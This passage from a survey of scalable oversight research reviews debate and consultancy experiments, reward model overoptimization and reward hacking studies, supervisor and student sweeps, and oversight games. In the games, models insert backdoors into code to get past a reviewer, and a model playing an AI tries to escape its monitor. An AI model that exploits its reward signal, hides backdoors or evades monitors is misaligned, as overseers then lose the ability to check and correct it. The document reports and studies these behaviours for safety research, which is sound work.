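People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The student's strength depended on how the researchers prompted it. When asked directly, the model tied with the average participant on MMLU, so the capability gap was zero. With the best of 20 lines of reasoning, the gap was 8.4 points. On QuALITY, the gap was 10.6 points when the model was asked directly and 18.3 points with the best of 20 lines of reasoning.

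The participants became more accurate but also too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When their pooled vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants who knew too little to check the model's claims sometimes accepted false ones because they sounded plausible.

The design also made supervision easier than it would be in practice. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, though their accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Removing the two strongest participants made it harder to notice cases where the model was no help.

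Bowman and colleagues used a single model, so their experiment gives only one point in a possible sweep over students. Repeating it with stronger models and similar participants would show whether the benefit of working with the model grows or shrinks. They do not claim that simple conversation will be enough to oversee more capable systems.

### Debate on contested claims

Judges in the Khan experiments had no reason to care which answer was right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose Covid-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They screened 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about Covid-19 were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles.

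GPT-4o played every debater and consultant, using reference sources it could cite. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy in which they could ask questions, and then gave a new verdict. The results come from 448 sessions of each kind. Consultants defended the correct answer in about half their sessions.

| Participants | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
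|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Accuracy was 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 15 points for people with mainstream views. It was about 5 points for skeptics, which could be due to chance.

Consultancy did much of its harm when consultants defended false answers to people who had started out right. Participants with mainstream views kept their correct answer in only 39.5% of those sessions, and skeptics in 60.9%.

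Climate claims appear only in a further test with language models as judges, so the study has no evidence about people judging them. In the experiments with model judges, GPT-4o played characters with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. The study changed the students only in these experiments, by varying whether the debaters knew which character they were addressing. Judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew and 77.3% when they did not. Debaters that could tailor their arguments did not mislead these judges more, but the 1.2-point difference is small, and people may react differently to arguments aimed at them.

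The 2026 human experiment by Carro and colleagues was larger, but it too had only one student. Ordering these studies by the strength of their students, from the 52-billion-parameter model of 2022 through GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, does not produce a valid student sweep, because the tasks, the judges and the help the judges received also changed. For example, accuracy in debate was 88% on hidden stories with GPT-4-Turbo and 70% on Covid claims with GPT-4o, but this does not mean that people were worse at overseeing GPT-4o.

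### Optimizing against a fixed reward model

In RLHF, a reward model does most of the supervising, and the student is the policy, the language model being trained. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so a policy that pushes its score high enough eventually produces responses that score well without being good, a problem called overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization while varying the student and the supervisor separately. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized policies to score well with the smaller models and used the gold model's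 score to measure how good the responses really were.

The researchers optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. They measured the amount of optimization with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the optimized responses become less like those the policy gave at the start. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, in units called nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the change in gold score:

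best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how much the responses improve early on, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. Setting each curve's slope to zero gives the position of its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score is back at its starting level at | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

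Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve still predicted the results well.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, both α and β changed smoothly with reward model size. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.79. So a policy can optimize further against a larger reward model before the quality of its responses declines.

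To test the effect of student size, Gao and colleagues held the reward model at 12 million parameters and compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but it did not overoptimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model faster.

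They repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and got similar results. The policies had 100 and 500 times as many parameters as the small reward model, and 0.4 and 2 times as many as the large one, so the ratio of student size to supervisor size does not seem to have mattered much for this finding.

Two policy sizes that differ by a factor of five are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers list this as a limitation. They also warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

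Best-of-16 sampling, the strongest search used in the human debate results, corresponds to 1.8 nats per argument, while Gao and colleagues went up to 10 nats. If persuading a judge resembles scoring well with a reward model, debate accuracy could still peak and then decline with more search than Khan and colleagues tried.

### How much search a supervisor can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how overoptimization depends on the amount of data used to train the reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The study used Qwen3-4B as the student throughout and let it search harder. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion.

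In their theory, the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a bell curve, and the reward model knows only what M pairwise comparisons reveal about it. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

When K is smaller than log M, more search improves the responses. Beyond that point the comparisons contain no further useful information, and extra search risks overoptimization. The amount of search a supervisor can support therefore grows only logarithmically with its data. Each additional nat of search requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and doubling the search requires roughly squaring their number.

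Results from experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the square-root-of-logarithm rule. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the rule, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues simulated the optimization by selecting and reweighting responses from the fixed student. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with a policy in training.

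In some training methods, the student learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Smaller students relied more on simple features such as response length, so in that respect larger students were easier to supervise.

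### Larger policies in 2026

Newer student sweeps in reinforcement learning cover more sizes than Gao and colleagues did, and their results are mixed.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied the policy from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed reward model that writes out its judgments. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings throughout. When it reasoned before its verdict, the largest policy's gold rating peaked highest but declined first. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded training.

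This looks like the faster overoptimization that Gao and colleagues expected but did not find. However, they compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas these peaks are measured in training steps. In their experiments, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps. A fair comparison would need the KL divergence of each policy at its peak. The paper reporting these peaks says that larger policies may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but that the curves do not establish why.

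*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a different kind of supervisor. GPT-4o-mini checked the students' medical answers against a list of criteria and gave credit for each criterion they met. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers.

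GPT-4o-mini gave all three students similar final scores, but the panel scored the larger students higher, so their answers really were better. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected still grew at a comparable rate for every size. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger students were better at the task and about equally prone to exploiting the supervisor.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the reward as well as student size. Its students answered safety questions about images and had up to 32 billion parameters. Larger students exploited the reward less, but even the largest did so under a poorly designed reward. Its "worse rate", one of the paper's measures of the damage, was 54.9%, compared with 26.4% for a student of the same size under an improved reward. Varying student size under the poor reward alone would not have shown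 that this improvement was possible. The improvement came from redesigning the reward, so it is not evidence that a more capable supervisor would have had the same effect.

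## Changing only the supervisor

A supervisor sweep measures b − c, the effect of a more capable supervisor plus the effect of the narrower gap. It estimates how much a better judge or labeller would improve oversight of a particular student. Experimenters can improve a supervisor by switching to a larger model, training the same model for longer, rewriting its instructions or dividing its work among specialists.

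### Debate gains in five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge more than consultancy does. In their debates, one copy of the student (the proposer) defends its own solution, another copy (the critic) agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. Consultancy leaves out the critic. The tasks were the 976 programming problems from earlier sections and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

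The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often verdicts of that kind are right with the share of cases of that kind the judge finds. A judge therefore cannot do well by always giving the same answer. Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the programming problems, so a judge that accepted all its solutions would have 73.7% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

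The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1, where 0.01 is one point.

| Task | Student (solve rate) | Supervisor (solve rate) | Capability gap | Gain of debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 8.5 points | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 13.2 points | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 8.7 points | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
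| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 50.0 points | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 31.7 points | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

The capability gap does not predict which pairs benefit. Two of the code pairs have gaps of 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate helped one by 14.0 points and the other by 1.4. The three pairs that benefited have the narrowest gap and the two widest. The judge's solve rate does not predict which pairs benefit either, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still gained from debate. The two pairs with the widest gaps both worked on puzzles, so the task could also explain part of the pattern. The experiment was too small to rule out gains of up to about 3 points for the gpt-oss pair and 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair.

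The student and the supervisor both change across these five pairs, so the pairs don't isolate the effect of changing the supervisor. They do suggest a better predictor than the capability gap.

### What the critic adds

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They score the critic on its own verdicts and compare it with a judge that sees only the proposer's answer. Calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts, the critic's lead was roughly 12 to 19 points in the three pairs that benefited from debate and about 1 point in the smaller Qwen pair. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was behind by about 6 points.

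This relationship is partly arithmetic. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic when it saw the critic's opinion. If a judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, its gain over judging alone has to be close to the critic's lead.

However, a judge will not necessarily make use of a better critic. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairs that benefited, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No human verified Opus's labels, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

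Two transcripts show how this works. One problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The total can never be less than 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge went through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge built a new test with three nodes, found that the program accepted an impossible total, and rejected the program.

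In the other problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer is 1. The critic identified that input. The gpt-oss-20B judge's output incorrectly stated that the program had a special case for zero, and the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. Moving from consultancy to debate reduced the share of cases in which the judge accepted a wrong solution from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. In training, these errors would reward a student for bad work.

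The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of this benefit. In the three pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they read the later rebuttals. For the larger Qwen pair, one critique cost about 2 cents per problem and a full debate about 6 cents. Using a second consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pair's score and lowered the smaller pair's by 5.6 points.

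Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. In both pairs that did not benefit, the critic's lead and the judge's checking failed together, so the study cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The researchers recommend measuring the critic's lead on a small labelled sample before relying on debate, but this measurement is possible only for tasks with an answer key.

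### Judging the same transcripts again

The study's cleanest test varies only the supervisor, although it compares only two. Elasky and colleagues took all the transcripts that Qwen3.5-122B had produced on the code problems and had Qwen3.5-122B judge them instead of Qwen3.5-35B. The solutions, arguments and critiques were identical, so any difference had to come from the judge.

They also tried both judges with a simpler prompt, which dropped the original's instructions to work through an example independently, to distrust the proposer's defence of its own code, to mark a solution wrong only with a concrete failing input, and to lean toward "correct" when in doubt. The table gives the judges' macro-F1.

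| What the judge reads | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Gain of debate over consultancy | +14.0 points | +7.3 points | +3.3 points | +1.9 points |

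With the original prompt, the larger judge scored 0.140 higher than the smaller one on answers alone and 0.113 higher in consultancy. In the two formats with a critic, their scores differed by less than 0.005. Debate's advantage was smaller with the larger judge because that judge did better without a critic. Scores with a critic stayed near 0.85, close to the critic's own score of about 0.86, so for this student and task a better critic would probably raise them more than a better judge would.

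The test cannot separate the effect of a better judge from the effect of a smaller capability gap. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B judge raised the supervisor's solve rate by 8.5 points and reduced the gap from 8.5 points to zero. The 122B judge may be better at checking code regardless of who wrote it, or a judge may find a student's code easier to check when the judge is as capable as the student. Adding a pair with the 122B judge and a student that solves about 82% of the problems would restore the original gap and show whether the improvement persists when the student improves too.

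The prompt experiment changed only the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions raised the 35B judge's score by 0.085 on answers alone and by 0.082 in consultancy, which is 60% to 70% of the gain from switching to the larger judge. A researcher who compared the two judges only under the original prompt would have attributed the whole difference to capability. The same simplification lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in every format, though the fall in consultancy could be due to chance. Formatting probably caused part of the drop, because the share of its debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. Researchers who vary the supervisor should therefore tune the instructions for each judge or at least try more than one prompt.

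The researchers also tried a supervisor sweep on the smaller Qwen pair, replacing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, but they did not report the results because the new judge got stuck repeating itself too often.

### Four judges for the same debaters

Earlier work covered more judges. Khan and colleagues had several models judge the same debates, but mostly on one reading task. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 supervisor sweep covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing. In three tasks the judge could not see an article, five tested knowledge or reasoning with nothing hidden, and one used images. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was the only judge on the image task.

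In nearly all cases debate beat consultancy. The comparison with a judge working alone is more demanding, and its result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

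Stronger judges were generally more accurate, but the benefit of debate did not grow steadily with the judge's strength. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and of the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that results from a judge equal to the debaters are weak evidence about overseeing a stronger model. They give most weight to the two middle judges, for which debate had little or no benefit.

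The evidence for that small benefit is one p-value of 0.037. Eight independent comparisons with no real effect would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. The sweep also mixes model families, so the order of the results may not reflect capability alone.

Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best on the hidden-article tasks when it could read the article. Debate recovered only part of the missing information.

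Showing the judge six solved examples did not significantly help, and asking it to reason step by step before ruling either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning distracts it from the better reasoning in the debaters' arguments. This seems to conflict with the later finding that debate helps judges that check claims for themselves. Both may hold if checking helps only when the judge is good at it, and models from 2024 often were not.

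The ranking of oversight methods also depended on the judge. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, and Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 84% of the questions where no information was hidden from the judge. A judge that always accepted its answer would therefore be 84% accurate without supervising. On these tasks, the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate, while the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both. Judges of all strengths were much better in open debate at noticing when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, an advantage that overall accuracy alone doesn't show.

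### Changing the debaters under two judges

In their student sweep, Kenton and colleagues had the same four models and a fifth debater, Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling, argue against one another. The main judge was Gemini Pro 1.5, and the researchers repeated the ratings with Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. These debates had one round, while those in the supervisor sweep had three, so the two sets of results do not form a single grid.

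On the hidden-article tasks, debaters with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate verdicts. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings and the resulting accuracy were both closer together. Gemini Pro 1.0 gave broadly similar results, although it rated Gemma 7B relatively higher. (Both judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they favour related models.)

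With Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge, three of the debaters were weaker models and the other two were also Gemini Pro 1.5. The capability gap in this student sweep therefore rose only from below zero to about zero. The result shows that better debaters can help a judge that is at least as capable as they are, but it doesn't show whether they help a weaker one.

### A supervisor trained for longer

A supervisor sweep can hold model size and pretraining constant. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) used AlexNet, the image classifier from the OpenAI vision experiment, and retrained only its last layer, for a different number of steps each time. The resulting supervisors differed only in the quality of their final classifier. The student was a DINO vision transformer with a strong ceiling of 74%.

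Performance gap recovered (PGR) was high when the supervisor's accuracy was near the ceiling and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. Since the student and the ceiling stayed the same, the decline must come from the supervisor or from the wider capability gap. As in earlier examples, a lower PGR does not necessarily mean a smaller gain in accuracy.

Liu and Alahi then made the supervision better without using a larger supervisor. They divided the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection among two, four or eight copies of AlexNet, each with a last layer trained only on its own categories. The method works in rounds:

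1. The student first learns from a single AlexNet that covers all the categories.
2. For each photo, the student's current guess determines which specialist supplies the label.
3. The method discards labels on which student and supervisor disagree too much.
4. The student trains on the remaining labels, and the next round uses narrower specialists.

If an oracle always picked the right specialist, the supervisors' combined accuracy would rise by more than 5 points each time their number doubled. The student's guesses achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single supervisor. On DomainNet, a dataset of images in different styles such as sketches and paintings, six specialists raised PGR by 14% to 17%.

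The oracle's figures partly reflect how the task was set up. A specialist that knows only 125 categories can hardly give an answer outside them, so choosing the right specialist rules out 875 of the 1,000 possible answers before it classifies the photo. Still, the student made most of these choices itself without correct labels, and the specialists were no larger than the original supervisor. Liu and Alahi compare the specialists to human experts, who cannot easily become more capable but have different specialities. They tested only image classification and do not know whether the method works for language.

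### When a better teacher produces a worse student

In the sweeps so far, a more accurate supervisor generally produced a better outcome or the same one. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that this holds only up to a point in distillation. Their students learned to predict web text entirely from a teacher's next-token predictions. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the teacher could be smaller or larger than the student. They measured the student's loss on real text, where lower is better.

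For a fixed student, a better teacher at first lowered the student's loss. Beyond some point, further improvement in the teacher raised it again, an effect called the capacity gap. The formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results has the form

student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The other letters in the bracket are constants. The factor g grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could achieve on ordinary text. The second term therefore represents how far the student falls short of copying its teacher, and it grows when the teacher is harder to copy.

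An invented example shows how the two terms compete:

| Teacher's loss | Small student's mimicry loss | Small student's total | Larger student's mimicry loss | Larger student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 0.06 | 2.66 | 0.03 | 2.63 |
| 2.40 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 2.45 |
| 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 0.18 | 2.38 |

The small student does best with the middle teacher, and the larger student with the strongest one. Busbridge and colleagues found the same tendency in their fitted law, where the best teacher's loss falls as the student grows. The effect of the supervisor thus depends on the student, and detecting this requires a grid that varies both. Their law predicted the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

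They also tested whether the teacher's size matters apart from its quality. They kept the students the same and trained teachers with many combinations of size and training data. The student's loss depended only on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with more training worked as well as a large one with less if both predicted text equally well. This is a direct argument against describing a supervisor by its parameter count.

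The capacity gap appears when the teacher is much more capable than the student, so the student's capability minus the supervisor's is negative. In oversight this difference is positive, so a human overseeing a superhuman system would not run into the problem, though distilling a large model into a small one can. The experiments also used text prediction, so they do not show that a very capable judge would make a student worse by rating its answers.

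### Equal accuracy, different students

Burns and colleagues found that labels with the same accuracy can teach a student very differently when the errors follow different patterns. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain why for a simple kind of student. They treat a supervisor's labels as the truth plus an error, and the student as a linear model that can represent some patterns and not others. The student copies the part of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest. With squared errors,

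supervisor's error = copied error + filtered error

student's error = floor + copied error

The floor is the error the student would have even with correct labels, because it cannot represent the whole truth. The student beats its supervisor when the filtered error is larger than the floor. If the student can represent the truth, the floor is zero and the gain equals the misfit term in Charikar and colleagues' theorem.

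Suppose a supervisor has an error of 5, made up of 4 in one pattern and 1 in another, and the student's error floor is 2. If the student can represent only the pattern with the smaller error, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the other pattern, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's. Li and Cai give an example in which supervisors with an error of 5 also produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6.

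When several supervisors are available, picking the most accurate one or weighting them by accuracy can be a bad choice, because a supervisor with large errors that the student filters out may be more useful than one with small errors that the student copies. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors were structured and 0.70 when they were spread evenly in all directions.

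More unlabelled data cannot solve this problem. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit the same supervisor labels and the same trained students. The student's floor is 1 in both cases. Under one truth, the student copies all of a supervisor's error, so its gain is 0 − 1 = −1. Under the other, it filters out 4 units of error, so its gain is 4 − 1 = 3. Someone without any correct labels cannot know which case applies, or whether to train the student or use the supervisor directly.

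A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose the weights. For m supervisors and n correct labels, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most about

v² × (m − 1) ÷ n

where v² is a limit on the average squared size of the labels. With three supervisors, 200 correct labels and v² = 1, the loss is at most 0.01. The size of the student does not appear in the formula. In practice this would mean training one student on each supervisor's labels and using the correct labels to decide how to combine the students.

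The theory covers linear students and squared error, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy and value diverge this much for real language models.

Li and Cai's result also seems to contradict the finding of Busbridge and colleagues that a teacher's loss alone determines how good its student will be. The results probably differ because all the teachers in the Busbridge study shared an architecture, a training method and a source of text, so two teachers with equal losses probably made similar mistakes. Li and Cai allow supervisors to make any mistakes. Accuracy may therefore be a good way to compare supervisors within one series of models, but a poor way to compare supervisors that learned in different ways.

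## Widening the gap in oversight games

The sweeps so far changed one model at a time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the student and the supervisor in a single grid. They had 14 language models each play both roles in four games in which a supervisor tries to keep a student in check. They then fitted curves to the results and extended them to wider capability gaps than they had tested.

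### A separate rating for each role

For each game, the researchers recorded how often each supervisor beat each student and fitted Elo ratings to the win rates. Each model gets two ratings per game, one as supervisor and one as student, because a model that is good at catching deception may be poor at deceiving. As with chat-arena ratings, the difference between the supervisor's rating and the student's rating predicts the supervisor's success rate.

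The measure of general capability is arena Elo, which ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. Plotting the game ratings against arena Elo gives one curve for supervisors and one for students. Engels and colleagues expect each curve to have three parts. Below some arena Elo g₁, a model cannot play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above a higher value g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between the two, the game rating rises in a straight line:

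- game rating = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- game rating = E₁ + m(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- game rating = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

Here g is the model's arena Elo, E₁ and E₂ are the heights of the lower and upper plateaus, and m is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, 100 more points of arena Elo add 50 points in the game.

The researchers first tried this plateau model on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three parts of the curve. Once a model had found the winning strategy, greater general capability could not improve its play.

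In the oversight games, the tested models may cover only part of the curve. The researchers therefore compared four versions of it (a plain line, two lines with a plateau at one end or the other, and the full curve) and used a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters to choose among them.

### Slopes in the four games

The games were:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers (the supervisors) discuss and vote to find one hidden Mafia player (the student), which eliminates a villager each night.
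- **Debate.** The debaters are the students and the judge is the supervisor.
- **Backdoor code.** The student edits a working program so that it gives a wrong answer on one chosen input, and the supervisor reviews the code for tampering.
- **Wargames.** In a five-turn role-playing exercise, the student plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and the supervisor plays its monitor, while Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates and decides who won.

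Engels and colleagues plot the fitted lines and describe the slopes in words, without printing their values.

| Game | Student's rating as arena Elo rises | Supervisor's rating as arena Elo rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Roughly flat | Rises |
| Backdoor code | Rises steeply | Rises slowly |
| Wargames | Roughly flat | Rises |

The debate result held on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, both curves were mostly flat. A flat student curve means that a judge did about equally well whichever model was debating, whereas accuracy rose with the debaters' strength in the student sweep by Khan and colleagues. However, Khan and colleagues defined strength differently, by how often a debater persuaded a judge. The MIT debates also used only 20 questions from each set. If a judge rules on each question once, its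 accuracy with one debater has a standard error of about 10 points, although the ratings pool many opponents.

In backdoor code, the student wins only if its program still passes the original tests, gives a wrong answer on the chosen input and gets past the supervisor. The first two conditions don't depend on the supervisor. More capable students met them more often, but when they did, their programs were no more likely to get past the supervisor than those of less capable students. The steep student slope therefore reflects programming skill more than a growing advantage over the supervisor.

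The evidence for a flat student curve is weakest in wargames. The paper describes the students' ratings as mostly constant, but the same team's forum summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that they also rose, more slowly and less regularly than the supervisors'. Students of all strengths used roughly similar strategies, which may be why the stronger ones did not win more.

### When the gap is the right variable

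The two slopes determine whether the capability gap alone can predict success. Let W be the supervisor's arena Elo, S the student's, and G = S − W the gap. On the sloping parts of the curves, a supervisor's game rating rises by p points for each point of arena Elo and a student's by q points. The student's lead in the game is

lead = k + qS − pW

where the offset k is the student's lead if both lines are extended back to an arena Elo of zero. Substituting W + G for S gives

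lead = k + qG + (q − p)W

If the slopes q and p are equal, the success rate depends only on the gap. Otherwise, a success rate "at a gap of 400" is incomplete without the supervisor's level W.

Suppose the supervisor's slope is 0.5, the student's slope is 1, the offset is −600 and the gap is always 400:

| Supervisor's arena Elo | Student's arena Elo | Supervisor's game rating | Student's game rating | Student's lead | Supervisor's success rate |
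|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1200 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 24% |
| 1000 | 1400 | 500 | 800 | 300 | 15% |
| 1200 | 1600 | 600 | 1000 | 400 | 9% |

If both slopes were 0.5 and the offset were zero, the student would lead by 200 points in every row and the success rate would stay at 24%. A laboratory that measured only the first pair and then had each generation of models supervise the next at the same gap would expect 24% in both cases.

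If the student's curve is flat (q = 0), the lead is k − pW, so success depends on the supervisor's capability and not on the student's. If the supervisor's curve is flat (p = 0), only the student's capability matters. Debate and wargames are close to the first case and backdoor code is closer to the second. In Mafia both slopes matter, but the supervisor's is steeper, so a fixed gap becomes easier to supervise as both models improve. By the paper's own descriptions, the gap alone is therefore not enough to predict success in any of the four games. (Like any grid, this one can give p and q but cannot show whether the gap has an effect of its own.)

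### Nested oversight

Engels and colleagues use the fitted lines to study nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises a stronger one still. This resembles bootstrapping in OpenAI's chess experiments, but there an intermediate model passed on imperfect labels, whereas here each step either succeeds or fails.

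If n steps divide the total gap G equally, each supervisor faces a student that is G ÷ n points above it in arena Elo. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. Adding a step makes each game easier but adds another game that a supervisor can lose.

In one of the paper's examples, both slopes are 1, the total gap is 500, and the final student leads the first supervisor by 300 points in the game. The Elo formula gives these success rates:

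| Steps | Gap per step | Success rate of each step | Success rate of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 250 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 167 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 125 | 61% | 14% |

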